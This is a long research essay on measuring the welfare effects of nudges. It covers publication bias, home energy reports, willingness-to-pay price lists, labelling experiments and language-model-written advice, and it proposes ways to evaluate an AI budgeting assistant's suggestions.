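Mertens, Herberz and colleagues pooled more than 200 studies in *The effectiveness of nudging* (2022) and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which researchers usually describe as small to medium. They also found signs of publication bias. Within months, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues corrected for that bias in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022), and the average fell to 0.04 standard deviations, with an uncertainty range that reached zero. They also found that effects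 varied a lot, so some nudges may work even if the average one doesn't.

Corrections of this kind depend on statistical assumptions about which results are missing. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) instead obtained the full records of two large "nudge units," teams that run trials for government agencies in the US, so no journal had filtered the results. Across 126 trials with 23 million people, the nudges increased the desired behavior by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in a set of trials from academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences in the nudges.

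This criticism mostly doesn't apply to the energy-report evidence, because Allcott had Opower's results from all 111 trials, published or not. At the three utilities that Allcott and Rogers studied, the standard deviation of electricity use across households was roughly 15 kWh a day. A saving of 0.6 kWh a day is therefore an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, the same as the corrected average that Maier and colleagues call no evidence for nudging. An effect that small can still be real, and worth having if it costs almost nothing to produce, but only a very large trial can detect it.

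### Nudges written by language models

Trials of energy nudges written by AI are not very large. The most informative so far took place in the dormitories of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior*, recruited 233 students, at most one per room, and randomly assigned them to three groups. A chatbot sent every student a weekly report on their electricity and hot-water use for five weeks in the winter of 2024–25. The first group had to follow a link and enter a code to read the report as text. The second got it as an image in the chat. The third got the image plus advice that a language model wrote using the student's profile, recent use and earlier exchanges. The advice suggested a change, described an everyday situation in which to make it, and expressed the likely savings in familiar terms.

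Rooms in the language-model group used 0.56 kWh less electricity a day than rooms in the text group. The language-model group cut its use by 32.4% from its earlier level, compared with 14.1% for the text group. The advice may not explain all of that difference, because the text report was also harder to open. Comparing the language-model group with the image group isolates the effect of the advice, and the difference there was 0.49 kWh a day. The language-model group used only one liter less hot water per person a day than the image group, a difference that chance could easily produce.

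An extra saving of 16 to 18 percentage points is far larger than the 1% or 2% from home energy reports, and there are several reasons to expect it to shrink. Only 169 of the 233 students provided enough usable data for the electricity analysis, and a trial of that size can detect only large effects. The students also typed in their own meter readings every day. A pilot study had found no systematic discrepancy between typed readings and screenshots, but the researchers didn't collect screenshots in the main trial, so a student who wanted to please the chatbot could have altered the numbers. Five weeks of weekly messages also can't show what happens once the messages stop. A follow-up survey three months later found little sign of a relapse, but it relied on self-reports.

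At the prices of the time, the advice cost about $8 per student and saved about $2 of electricity and water. The computing cost should fall. A more lasting problem may be that the advice had the most effect on students with the least to correct, since a statistical model of individual responses predicted the largest savings among those who already cared more about conservation.

The same research group had earlier run a larger study of what people say they would do. For *Potential of large language model-powered nudges for promoting daily water and energy conservation*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,515 Tsinghua students and kept 1,416 valid responses. One group saw no nudge, another saw a sample usage report, and a third saw the sample report plus suggestions from a language model. None of the students saw their own data. They rated their intention to conserve on a five-point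 scale, and the group averages were 3.63, 3.79 and 3.93, respectively.

The abstract reports that nudges raised intentions among 86.9% to 98.0% of participants. These percentages are the share of students for whom a statistical model predicted an increase. Each student saw only one version, so nobody observed the increase directly. The students who saw the language model's suggestions ranked them as the least useful part of the message. The survey supports the idea that personalized advice sounds persuasive, but the dormitory trial is the better guide to whether people act on it.

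Little is known about whether such effects last. *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly for exercise, using videos that put each participant's face on the body of someone fitter doing the same exercises. Every day for four weeks, one group watched their videos before doing a wall sit and as many crunches as they could. The other group got ordinary instructions. In the final week, the video group's improvement since the first day was still much larger on both exercises. But most of the extra improvement came early, and by the fourth week the two groups were improving at about the same pace. The finding is tentative because only 15 of the original 31 participants were still active at the end. It resembles the energy-report results, where the response to each new letter faded but the accumulated change remained.

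### Comfort, time and annoyance

Meters don't measure lost comfort, time spent or annoyance, all of which count in the welfare calculation. The closest measure of annoyance in the utilities' data on home energy reports is the share of households that opt out, which was about 0.6% in the first year of an average program and about 2% over the several years that Allcott and Rogers studied. These figures probably understate annoyance, because households have to contact the utility to opt out, and recycling the letter is easier.

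How households saved energy is largely unknown. Allcott and Rogers report that when surveys asked about conservation, the only substantial difference between households that received letters and those that didn't was in joining the utilities' other programs. Nobody can tell from these data how much comfort people lost, because that depends on whether they did something like replace a light bulb or turn off the air conditioning in July.

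The dormitory trial did only slightly better. The students who received the language model's advice rated their satisfaction with it, and the average rose from 3.91 to 4.17 out of 5 over the later rounds. The researchers didn't ask the other two groups, so the ratings can't show whether students liked the advice more than a plain report. Chat logs recorded how long each session lasted (under two minutes), but not how long students spent following the suggestions. The article reports no measure of comfort or annoyance, even though Li and colleagues suggest discomfort as one reason students saved less hot water than electricity. The meters covered whole rooms, which house two to four students at Tsinghua, so roommates who never joined the trial may have felt some of the discomfort.

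In the survey of intentions, students reported whether they feel bad about using more water and energy than necessary. They answered before seeing any nudge, so their answers describe the participants rather than the message's effect on them. Afterward, they rated how much they supported such messages and how helpful they found them. Those ratings are closer to approval of a policy than to a feeling about receiving the messages every week.

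The exercise study is the exception, since participants in both groups regularly reported how much they enjoyed the exercises. In the video group, enjoyment rose during the first week and then fell back toward the control group's level, but the group kept its lead in performance. One participant told He and colleagues that treating the exercise as a task had "totally dampened my enthusiasm."

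## Experiments that ask people to pay for, or to avoid, a nudge

Comfort, time and annoyance are hard to measure separately, but researchers can measure them together by finding out what people would give up to keep a nudge or to get rid of it. If a household saves $10 on its gas bill but would pay only $5.70 for the letters that led to the saving, it must be losing $4.30 in other ways, though researchers can't tell which from its willingness to pay (WTP) alone.

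Allcott and Kessler ran the leading experiment of this kind with Central Hudson Gas and Electric, a utility in upstate New York. Opower randomly chose half of 19,929 households that buy natural gas and sent each of them up to four home energy reports in the winter of 2014–15. At the end of the winter, the researchers asked the recipients how they would value four more reports the next winter. By then the recipients knew what the reports were like, and more reports would still give them new information, since each one has new tips and an updated comparison with the neighbors.

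### How a price list works

The survey used a multiple price list, a series of choices that trade the same good against different amounts of money. In each choice, the household picked either four more reports plus a check, or a check alone.

| Four more reports plus a check for | Or only a check for | Choosing the reports means they are worth at least |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $1 | −$9 |
| $10 | $5 | −$5 |
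| $10 | $9 | −$1 |
| $10 | $10 | $0 |
| $9 | $10 | $1 |
| $5 | $10 | $5 |
| $1 | $10 | $9 |

A household that chooses the reports in the top five rows and the check in the bottom two values the reports at between $1 and $5.

The utility promised to draw one row by lottery and send each household whatever it had chosen there. This made it best to answer honestly, because an answer couldn't change the amounts on offer or which row was drawn, only what the household would get if that row came up. Suppose the reports are worth $3 to a household, but it answers as though they were worth $6. If the row with the $5 check is drawn, it gets the reports and the check, together worth $8 to it, when it could have had $10. If it instead understates their value and answers as though they were worthless, it gets $10 in the row with the $9 check, when it could have had the reports and the check, together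 worth $12 to it.

Economists call a procedure like this incentive-compatible. The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, common in laboratory studies, applies the same principle to bids. A person states the most they would pay, the experimenter draws a price at random, and the person buys at that price if it is no higher than their bid. Because the bid affects whether they buy but not the price, they gain nothing by bidding less than their true maximum.

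In the New York lottery, the researchers gave the top row a 98.6% chance of being drawn and each of the others 0.2%, because Central Hudson had to keep sending reports to most households to meet a state conservation requirement. In the top row, 94% of respondents had chosen the reports. The survey didn't mention the odds. Answering truthfully is still the best strategy when a row has any chance of being drawn, but a household that knew the odds would have had little reason to think hard about six of its seven answers.

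The top three rows are for people who dislike the reports. Anyone who chooses a $9 check over the reports plus $10 is paying $1 to avoid the reports. A list that started at zero would have recorded all such people as indifferent. Judging from the distribution of answers, that would have raised respondents' average willingness to pay from $2.97 to roughly $4.30, enough to make the program look far better than it was.

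### What the reports were worth

When the answers are weighted to represent all recipients, the households were willing to pay an average of $2.81 for a second year of reports, but few were close to that average. According to J-PAL's *The Welfare Effects of Behavioral Energy Conservation in the United States*, one in five valued the reports at $9 or more, while 34% preferred not to receive them even for free. About 15% of respondents would have given up a dollar to avoid them.

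In the final version of the study, which appeared in the *American Economic Journal: Applied Economics* in 2019, Allcott and Kessler estimate that the reports cut the average household's gas bill by $4.91 in the second winter. The households therefore valued the reports at 57% of the money saved, and the other $2.10 is the net cost of saving it. Adding the rest of society gives two very different totals:

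| Dollars per household, second year | Counting the bill saving as the household's gain | Using willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Household's gain | 4.91 | 2.81 |
| Cost of the program | −2.22 | −2.22 |
| Utility's lost margin | −2.53 | −2.53 |
| Less harm from pollution | 2.71 | 2.71 |
| Social gain | 2.87 | 0.77 |

The larger total is 3.7 times the smaller, which is the overstatement Allcott and Kessler report. Their 2016 draft put it at almost six times. The ratio changed a lot because its denominator, the social gain, is close to zero. The draft multiplied gas savings by an average price. Heavier users pay less for each extra unit, so the final version estimates the effects on bills and on the utility's revenue directly. This raised the social gain from $0.49 to $0.77. The hidden cost changed proportionally much less, from $2.42 to $2.10.

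Even the $2.10 estimate of the hidden cost is rough, because the standard error on the $4.91 bill saving is about half the saving itself. The 95% range for the saving runs from roughly 15 cents to $9.70, and a true saving of $2.81 would imply no hidden cost. The calculation also assumes that the first winter's reports were no longer lowering bills by the second winter. If they still were, part of the $4.91 came from reports the households had already received. On the other hand, households interviewed by phone expected to save more than $4.91, and if they had that larger saving in mind, the implied hidden cost is larger.

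The estimate of the social gain depends much less on the meter data. Central Hudson's margin on a unit of gas is about as large as the harm the unit does to other people, so the lost margin and the avoided harm nearly cancel, however much energy households save. The social gain is therefore mostly WTP minus the cost of running the program. The reports raised social welfare only if households valued them at more than about $2.04 on average.

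Allcott and Kessler also apply the 57% figure to a typical four-year electricity program, which lowers its social gain from $197 to $97 per household. The difference is $620 million when scaled up to all the energy that Opower's customers had saved by January 2017. This calculation is speculative, as they acknowledge, because it applies a ratio from one gas program's second winter to years of electricity savings elsewhere.

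### Guilt, pride and the neighbors

The experiment gives some idea of how much feelings contribute to the total. A random third of the surveys included a reminder that the reports compare people's energy use with their neighbors'. WTP was $0.69 lower in that group. If the reminder had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise about 8% of the time. A reminder about the environment made no clear difference.

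In the phone survey, 49% of people said they would like the reports less without the comparison, and only 11% said they would like them more. Most people reported feeling neither proud nor guilty, and those who felt something felt good more often than bad. But households that used more gas were more likely to feel pressured or guilty. Glaeser's emotional tax would produce this pattern, because it falls most heavily on people who consume the most.

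Feelings, or something else unrelated to gas, must also explain the valuations of the 39% who expected more reports to save them nothing. If the reports mattered only through energy use, these people should have valued them at zero, but their valuations were as widely spread as everyone else's, from under −$9 to over $9.

An average can hide large gains for some people and large losses for others. In *Measuring the Welfare Effects of Shame and Pride* (2022), Butera and colleagues studied a program that publicized how often members of a YMCA came to exercise. Beforehand, they asked members what they would pay to be in the program, or to stay out of it, at each level of attendance they might reach. The answers put a price on being seen as a regular and on being seen as someone who never comes. Publicity got people to exercise more. It also made frequent visitors considerably better off and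 infrequent ones considerably worse off, which an evaluator who asked only for one overall price could miss.

### Who answered, and how carefully

Only 24.5% of the New York households answered the survey by mail or phone. This is the experiment's most serious weakness, because the first copy of the survey came in the same envelope as the last report, so people who throw the reports away unopened never saw it. Those people presumably value the reports at about zero. The bias is visible in the data, where households that returned the first copy valued the reports at $4.36 on average, compared with $2.58 for those that answered only a later copy, sent separately.

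Allcott and Kessler reply that the phone interviews, which didn't depend on anyone opening an envelope, gave nearly the same average as the later mailing. The interviewers called each number up to eight times, and people who were hard to reach valued the reports about as much as people who picked up at once. If people who were reluctant to answer also cared less about the reports, the hard-to-reach group should have valued them less.

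This argument works well for people who are busy but less well for people who refuse to talk to their utility at all. If every household that didn't respond valued the reports at zero, average WTP would be $0.60, and the program would have lost about $1.44 per household. Allcott and Kessler consider that assumption unrealistic, and it probably is. But a much smaller share of zeros would erase the gain. If 27% of recipients valued the reports at zero and the rest at $2.81, the average would fall to the break-even point of $2.04. Allcott and Kessler cite a government figure that 44% of unsolicited mail goes unread, although people surely open more of the mail from their gas company.

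The evidence suggests that people thought about their choices, even though the stakes were small. Only 2% of the mailed lists contained contradictory choices, and the 87 households that sent back two usable copies gave very similar answers on both. Valuations also fit with what people said elsewhere in the survey. In the phone interviews, those who felt inspired by the reports valued them at $3.36 more than those who didn't, and those who felt pressured valued them at $1.02 less. All six households that had opted out of the program and answered the survey had a negative WTP.

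People's answers can be consistent and still all be too high or all too low. For example, people may spend a surprise check more freely than money from their own pockets. Allcott and Kessler reply that if a bias causes the difference, it isn't obvious which of the two prices to use. That's fair, but it leaves some doubt about whether a 77-cent gain is really a gain or a loss.

### Whether people can forecast what a nudge will do

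Treating WTP as the household's gain also assumes that people know what the nudge does for them. Here the researchers rely on respondents' experience of receiving the reports for a winter. When interviewers asked how much the reports had saved the average household, the typical guess was well above the true figure of $4.77 for the first winter. If people overestimate the savings, they will tend to pay too much for the reports, so the true gain would be smaller than $2.81. Allcott and Kessler treat this cautiously because the guesses varied widely and respondents weren't paid for accuracy.

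For reminders, the mistake seems to go the other way. In *Is Attention Produced Optimally?*, Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues (2022) offered 2,306 online workers a bonus for completing a survey that would open two days to six weeks later. Before learning their bonus and delay, the workers said what they would pay for three reminder emails for each possible combination of the two. The procedure also made it partly random who received the emails, so the researchers could measure how much the emails helped.

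People may be willing to pay little for reminder emails because they find them irritating, even if they don't undervalue them. The experiment accounts for this by comparing willingness to pay (WTP) at different bonuses, since the irritation is the same whatever the bonus. With bonuses of $3 or $4, the emails raised the share of people who finished the survey by 29 percentage points, so each extra dollar of bonus should have made the emails worth about 29 cents more. WTP rose by only 7 cents per extra dollar. With bonuses of $11 or $12, the emails raised completion by 16 points, and WTP rose by 2 cents per extra dollar. Across all the conditions, Bronchetti and colleagues estimate that people underestimated the effect of reminders by 84%.

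They also tested whether experience helps, and it didn't. In a separate experiment, 1,465 people earned money for judging whether an image contained more correct or more incorrect sums. Participants could pay to see 10 sums instead of 100, which made them 19 percentage points more accurate. Each extra dollar of reward should therefore have added 19 cents to what they would pay for the shorter task. It added 10 cents at first, and only 3 cents after they had done a round of both versions. Some had happened to do just as well on the long version, and they seem to have given that result too much weight. People probably learn even less from a winter of energy reports, because the savings are hard to distinguish from the ordinary ups and downs of a gas bill.

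Willingness to pay is better evidence about some parts of a nudge's value than others. For example, a person knows whether a nightly message is annoying but may have little idea how many late fees it has prevented.

### Choosing who gets the nudge

Valuations vary widely, but inertia makes it hard to solve this by letting people decide for themselves. Any household could have stopped the reports with a phone call, and a third of the survey's respondents would rather not have had them, but only 16 of the nearly 10,000 recipients had opted out by September 2015. Inertia also keeps people from signing up. When a utility in Ohio heavily advertised free reports to 250,000 customers, 1.5% signed up.

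The 2016 draft estimates that if everyone who valued the reports at more than their social cost signed up and nobody else did, about 40% of households would join, and the total gain would be 12 times that of the existing program. At Ohio's sign-up rate, the gain would be about the same as the existing program's, even if the few who joined were the ones who valued the reports most.

Allcott and Kessler therefore propose a "smart default." The utility would predict each household's welfare gain from data such as past gas use, income and the age of the house, enroll the households with the highest predictions, and let them opt out. In the published article, targeting of this kind doubles the welfare gain. Weak predictions are enough to do this because the gain without targeting is only 77 cents. The half of households with the highest predicted WTP valued the reports at $3.32 on average, compared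 with just under $3 for all households, and a typical prediction missed by more than $7.

The gain from targeting depends on what the algorithm predicts. In the draft, sending reports to the households with the largest predicted energy savings raised the gain from $0.49 to $0.78 per recipient, while choosing households by predicted welfare raised it to $1.26. In *Using Machine Learning to Target Treatment*, Knittel and Stolper predicted how each household's electricity use would respond and found that targeting raised net benefits by between 12% and 120%, depending on the year and on how they defined welfare. An AI company would be tempted to target by response too, because its logs show how users respond to nudges but not what they would pay to receive or avoid them. A model trained on those logs would learn to send budgeting messages to the people most likely to act on them.

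### People who hide from a nudge

Researchers can sometimes tell whether people dislike a nudge without a survey, by observing whether they make an effort to avoid it.

In the classic case, *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving* (2012), DellaVigna, List and Malmendier hung flyers on some doorknobs announcing when a door-to-door fundraiser would visit, so that people could stay home if they enjoyed giving or go out if they dreaded being asked. The flyer reduced the share of households that opened the door by 9% to 25%. When it included a "do not disturb" box to tick, giving fell by 28% to 42%. Much of the money from an unannounced visit evidently comes from people who would rather not have been asked. The researchers conclude that such drives can leave the people they visit worse off on average, even though they raise money for charity.

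Damgaard and Gravert found a similar pattern with email in *The hidden costs of nudging* (2018). Reminders from a charity increased donations but also led more people to leave its mailing list. A charity that counted only the donations would send too many reminders, because it would overlook the irritation to its readers and the loss of subscribers.

Avoidance is a real choice made in ordinary life, and a company can observe it for every user. But it has no natural unit. Unsubscribing shows that the emails bother someone more than a few clicks do, but not by how much, and converting that into dollars requires a model with its own assumptions. Staying subscribed shows very little about how much someone values the emails.

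### Pricing an assistant's suggestions

No study published by December 2026 appears to have asked users of an AI assistant to pay for its unrequested suggestions or to pay to avoid them. The dormitory trial by Li and colleagues, the closest counterpart to the energy-report experiments, didn't measure how much students would have paid for the weekly advice.

Several studies ask people to bid for AI itself. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) let 577 American adults bid to use an AI tool on a diagram task that paid 50 cents for success. Bids averaged 27 cents among people who had seen the tool make one error in ten and 21 cents among those who had seen five. Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky (2026) registered an experiment, *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*, that takes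 bids for AI access after participants have worked both with and without it. *PRISM-X* (2026) took bids for personalized models, and *What is Generative AI Worth?* asked how much people would accept to give up chatbots for a month.

None of these prices is for a nudge alone. A person might pay $20 a month for an assistant and another $3 to stop it from commenting on their dinners. In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, the lowest possible bid is zero, which makes sense for a tool that people can decline to use. For an unwanted message, a minimum of zero would fail to record how much people would pay to avoid it, which is the mistake the top rows of the New York list were there to prevent.

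*Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026) studied users' preferences through the settings they chose. Sixteen people tried a proactive assistant called SpotMe and configured how much initiative it should take and what kinds of support it should offer. Settings like these show what users prefer when they don't have to pay for their choice, but not whether an interruption is a minor annoyance or a reason to cancel the subscription.

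The New York design would transfer easily to the budgeting assistant. The company would send the evening messages to a random group of users for three months, then offer everyone in the group a price list that trades three more months of messages against credits on their bill. They would keep the assistant whatever they chose, so their answers would concern only the messages. The company would compare their spending with a holdout group's to measure how much the messages had reduced it. If the average user spent $300 a month less and valued the messages at $20 a month, the hidden cost would be $280 a month, presumably mostly from giving up dinners and shopping that people had wanted.

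The company would need a much wider price list than the New York study's for messages that affect hundreds of dollars of spending. The New York list ran from −$9 to $9, and 27% of respondents still had values outside that range, so the researchers had to guess at them. The least favorable guess they tried lowered average WTP from $2.81 to $2.34. The company could also run separate lists for generic messages and for messages that draw on the user's bank records, and the difference in WTP would measure how much users value personalization. If it partly randomized who received the messages, as Bronchetti and colleagues did, it could check whether the people who would pay to stop the messages are the ones whose spending the messages change most.

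The survey should probably not appear in the app, or at least not only there, because a pop-up reaches only people who still open the assistant. The first New York survey similarly reached people who still opened their reports, and their average was more than 50% higher than that of people who answered only the later mailing. Reaching users who have muted the assistant would take an email or a phone call. Experience may also be a poorer guide than it was for letters, because one winter's energy reports look much like the last, while the model that writes the evening messages could be replaced before the three months are up.

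## Experiments that measure each person's mistake

People who misjudge what a nudge does for them, as the online workers did with reminder emails, will also misprice it. Researchers can avoid asking people to price the nudge by setting up a choice whose best answer they can calculate for each person. They record how far each person is from that answer, introduce the nudge, and check whether people get closer.

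Suppose a driver would pay the same amount to lease either of two sedans if gas were free. One gets 23 miles per gallon (MPG) and the other gets 30. At 12,000 miles a year and $3 a gallon, the first costs $365 a year more to run, so the driver should value it at $365 less. If the driver values it at $200 less, the mistake is $165. A label that raises the difference in the driver's valuation to $350 nearly eliminates the mistake. A label that raises it to $600 produces a mistake of $235 in the other direction, but would look more effective in a trial that measured only demand for the less efficient car.

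### Two cars and four labels

Allcott and colleagues ran this experiment in April 2021 on a panel recruited to represent the US population. Participants reported how far they had driven in 2019 and what they had paid for gas, then said how much they would pay to lease each of four sedans if gas were free. Subtracting each person's gas costs from these amounts gave that person's best choice. Participants then chose between the 23-MPG car and a 30-MPG car at various prices without seeing a label. After that, four of five randomly assigned groups chose again with a label. Nobody leased a car, but each participant earned between $1 and $10, depending on how good one of their choices, drawn at random, was according to their earlier answers.

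Without labels, people overvalued the 23-MPG car by an average of $135 a year, as if they were ignoring 44% of the difference in gas costs. The labels reduced how much they valued it relative to the alternative by an average of $59.

Measuring how much the effect varied is harder, because people rarely give the same answer twice, even without labels. The group without labels shows how much answers vary anyway, and any extra variation in the other groups must come from the labels. By this method, the effects had a standard deviation of $174, about three times the average effect. If the effects follow a bell curve, as Allcott and colleagues assume, the labels made more than a third of people value the 23-MPG car more highly.

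The people who overvalued the car most didn't respond noticeably more than anyone else, so most of the variation in responses was noise. If everyone had responded by exactly $59, the labels would have raised welfare by $4.36 per car per year, including the benefit of less carbon pollution. The uneven responses reduced welfare by $4.43, leaving a net loss of 7 cents.

That total is very uncertain. The standard error from estimating how people's mistakes relate to their responses is about $13 per car on its own, so the experiment can't distinguish a gain from a loss. Reducing this error to $2 would take roughly 50,000 participants, but the main analysis has 1,267. Allcott and colleagues had already excluded 822 people with extreme answers to make the estimates more precise.

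The published appendix gives results for each label, assuming no tax on the less efficient car:

| Label | Average effect on the 23-MPG car's value | Standard deviation of effects | Welfare effect per car per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official MPG rating | −$69 | $201 | −$14.14 |
| Yearly fuel cost for an average driver | −$67 | $174 | +$6.69 |
| Yearly fuel cost for this participant | −$37 | $116 | +$3.42 |
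| SmartWay badge for low emissions | −$64 | $191 | +$5.99 |

The personalized label, in the third row, is the closest to what an AI assistant might say. Its average effect was the smallest and could be due to chance. Its effects varied the least, as one would hope of a number that is right for each reader. Someone choosing labels by their average effect would drop this one first and keep the MPG rating, the only label estimated to reduce welfare. But only about 250 people saw each label, and most of these differences could be due to chance.

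The personalized label should have influenced heavy drivers more than light ones, because it showed them a larger difference in cost. The estimates point that way but are too imprecise to confirm it. The label's figures came from the mileage and gas price that participants had typed in, information an assistant often lacks. An assistant that guesses a user's mileage from old conversations would add its own errors to the user's.

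### Soda and warning labels

The second experiment recruited 2,619 people through Facebook ads. It used real drinks, but the best choice was much less certain. Participants answered 28 questions about nutrition and said how far they agreed that they drank sugary drinks "more often than I should." Three days later, they chose between 12-packs of their favorite sugary drinks and sugar-free drinks with similar flavors. They first chose without labels, and three of the four groups then chose again with a label. About a fifth of participants received a 12-pack they had chosen, with its price deducted from their $15 payment.

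To estimate bias, Allcott and colleagues assumed that an unbiased person would know as much about nutrition as a dietitian and would never report drinking too much. They converted each participant's shortfall into dollars using earlier research on how knowledge and self-control relate to soda consumption. By this measure, people overvalued a 12-pack of sugary drinks, which costs about $4, by $2.56. The estimate depends on the assumption that poor knowledge and weak self-control cause the extra drinking. If people with a sweet tooth also take less interest in nutrition, the researchers have counted some of that taste as bias.

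The labels reduced how much people valued a 12-pack of sugary drinks by an average of 43 cents. They had somewhat less effect on people with larger estimated biases, so they were targeted less well than if they had affected everyone equally.

| | Magnified nutrition facts | Stop-sign warning | Graphic warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect on a 12-pack's value | −45¢ | −34¢ | −51¢ |
| Standard deviation of effects | 89¢ | 59¢ | $1.04 |
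| How much weaker the effect is per extra dollar of bias | 3¢ | 7¢ | 15¢ |
| Welfare effect, ignoring feelings | +12¢ | +10¢ | +10¢ |
| Average willingness to pay for the label | about $2 | above zero | about −$1 |

The graphic warning changed behavior the most but did slightly worse on welfare than the nutrition label. One reason is that people responded to it more unevenly, perhaps because its meaning is vaguer. It was also badly targeted, with an effect almost three times smaller among people who said they "definitely" drank too much than among everyone else.

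These problems cost the graphic warning only about 2 cents relative to the nutrition label. People's feelings about the labels make a much bigger difference. The average participant said they would pay about $1 to keep the graphic warning off a 12-pack and about $2 to have the nutrition label on one. People who didn't want a label most often said that it would make them feel bad. Counting these amounts would turn the graphic warning's small gain into a large loss. But the questions were hypothetical, and $2 seems too much for a larger copy of information already on the package. It's safer to conclude only that people like the nutrition label and dislike the graphic warning.

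A tax on sugary drinks, which some US cities have, would also change the results. When the tax is set at its best level, all three labels reduce total welfare in the model, and the graphic warning reduces it most.

### Judging a lesson by the mistakes it removes

Financial education raises a similar problem. Courses usually aim to make people save more, so evaluators check whether participants score higher on a test and save more afterward. *Evaluating Deliberative Competence* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi, 2022) compared two versions of a lesson, one with practice and feedback and one without. The two versions did equally well on the usual measures, but only the one with practice and feedback made people's mistakes smaller on average.

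In a made-up example, a savings product is worth $20 to each of two people. Ana doesn't understand compound interest and values it at $14, while Ben values it correctly.

| | Ana's valuation | Ben's valuation | Average valuation | Average size of mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lesson | $14 | $20 | $17 | $3 |
| Lesson that teaches the calculation | $20 | $20 | $20 | $0 |
| Pep talk about saving | $17 | $23 | $20 | $3 |

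Both lessons raise the average valuation by $3, but the pep talk cuts Ana's mistake from $6 to $3 and gives Ben a new $3 mistake, so the average mistake stays the same. An evaluator who squared the mistakes before averaging them would give the pep talk some credit, because two $3 mistakes then count for less than one $6 mistake. The choice between averaging mistakes and averaging their squares matters when advice replaces a few large mistakes with many small ones.

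In an earlier version of the paper, *A Method for Evaluating the Quality of Financial Decision Making* (2018), Ambuehl and colleagues warned that the brief, rhetoric-heavy lessons common in adult financial education can change behavior through unintended mechanisms. Such lessons may therefore score well on the usual measures without improving decisions. A cheerful assistant that keeps telling its users to save could also score well without helping them decide better.

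Ambuehl and colleagues also show that their measure can still be interpreted in terms of welfare when people's decisions have other flaws that the researchers haven't studied. This is useful for testing an assistant, because nobody can list everything that might be wrong with a user's decisions.

### Inferring the mistake from the response

Measuring mistakes one person at a time is slow, but hundreds of trials have already recorded how people respond to nudges. In *Judging Nudging*, List, Rodemeier and colleagues (2023) found a way to estimate welfare from those trials and came to a more favorable view of nudges.

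Their main assumption is that nudges work by correcting mistakes. If a nudge reduces electricity use as much as an 11% price rise would, and it does so by removing a mistake completely, then people must have been overvaluing electricity by about 11% of its price. The calculation needs only the average effect of nudges and the average effect of price changes. A larger successor, *The Value of Behavioral Policies* (List, Rodemeier and colleagues, 2026), draws on 610 studies in five markets. It estimates the yearly welfare gain per person or household, starting from a market without taxes or subsidies:

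| Market | Price change with the same effect as the average nudge | Gain from the nudge | Gain from the best tax or subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 11% rise | $104 | $744 |
| Cigarettes | 28% rise | $104 | $69 |
| Flu shots | 104% cut | $28 | $61 |
| Water | 17% rise | $23 | $26 |
| Alcohol | 34% rise | $196 | $278 |

Nudges produced larger gains per dollar of public money in all five markets, but taxes or subsidies produced larger total gains in four. The gap is widest for electricity because most of the problem there is pollution. List and colleagues estimate the harm to other people at 19 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with an implied mistake of 1.4 cents. Their estimate for electricity nudges is probably too high, because it uses an average saving of 4.75%, more than twice what Allcott found across Opower's trials.

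The main disagreement is over whether nudges reduce or increase the spread of people's mistakes. In the model List and colleagues use, a nudge's main advantage over a uniform tax is that it reduces this spread. They find that a nudge beats the best tax when people's biases vary by more than the average harm to others. But in the label experiments, the nudges increased the spread.

Allcott and colleagues reply that the model assumes a nudge reduces everyone's mistake by the same proportion, an assumption that doesn't fit their data. The drink labels' average effect was 17% of the average bias. If the labels had removed 17% of each person's bias, their effect would have been 17 cents stronger for each extra dollar of bias, but it was 8 cents weaker. Errors in measuring bias could hide a relationship, but they wouldn't normally reverse it.

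They also object that List and colleagues use differences in average effects between studies to estimate how much responses vary. Ten different letters might each reduce average electricity use by 2%, even if some households cut back by 10% and others not at all.

List and colleagues accept part of this. In 2023 they noted that their estimates would overstate the benefits of nudges if people's responses varied for reasons unrelated to their bias. In 2026 they repeated the analysis, assuming that nudges remove only 44% of the bias for electricity and water and 17% for the other markets, based on the label experiments. Under that assumption, taxes or subsidies did better than nudges in all five markets. The new analysis still left out the noise that nudges add to people's choices, so they describe its estimates for nudges as an upper bound. The two groups now largely agree that nudges can rarely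 replace taxes, but they still disagree about how often nudges make decisions worse.

In the 2026 analysis, assuming that a nudge corrects a smaller share of the mistake makes its estimated benefit larger in every market. People's observed response to the nudge is fixed, so if that response corrected only part of the mistake, the original mistake must have been larger, and correcting part of it must have been worth more. An AI company that used this method on its own logs would be assuming that its messages help, and it would estimate a larger benefit the more its users followed them.

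### AI advice with a known best answer

Some experiments on AI advice already use tasks with known answers. Anthis and colleagues used a diagram task, and the Behavioural Insights Team designed each of its scenarios around a known bias. But an average success rate may not show who benefited. Suppose an assistant is right 80% of the time and everyone copies it. Without it, half the users would have been right 50% of the time and the other half 95%. The average rises from 72.5% to 80%, but the better half's success rate falls by 15 points.

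Choukhmane and colleagues examined differences between users as well as the average in their simulation, but only a trial with real users can show who follows the advice. The car experiment could be adapted for this, using two phone plans that are identical except for price. Suppose one costs $25 a month plus $5 per gigabyte of data, and the other costs $45 with unlimited data. A user who needs 2 gigabytes a month should be willing to pay up to $10 a month extra for the first plan, and a user who needs 6 should be willing to pay up to $10 extra for the second. The company would ask users how much more they would pay for one plan than the other, show the assistant's advice to a random half, and ask everyone again. It could then report whether mistakes became smaller, how much the effect varied, and whether the users who had been most wrong improved the most. Adding a group whose assistant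 favors a sponsored plan would show whether the test can detect bad advice.

Even this test would be somewhat artificial. People may take more care over two options in a survey than over a phone bill, and they may follow the advice because they think the researchers want them to. Allcott and colleagues doubt that their estimates would hold outside their experiments, but they expect differences between people to matter elsewhere too.

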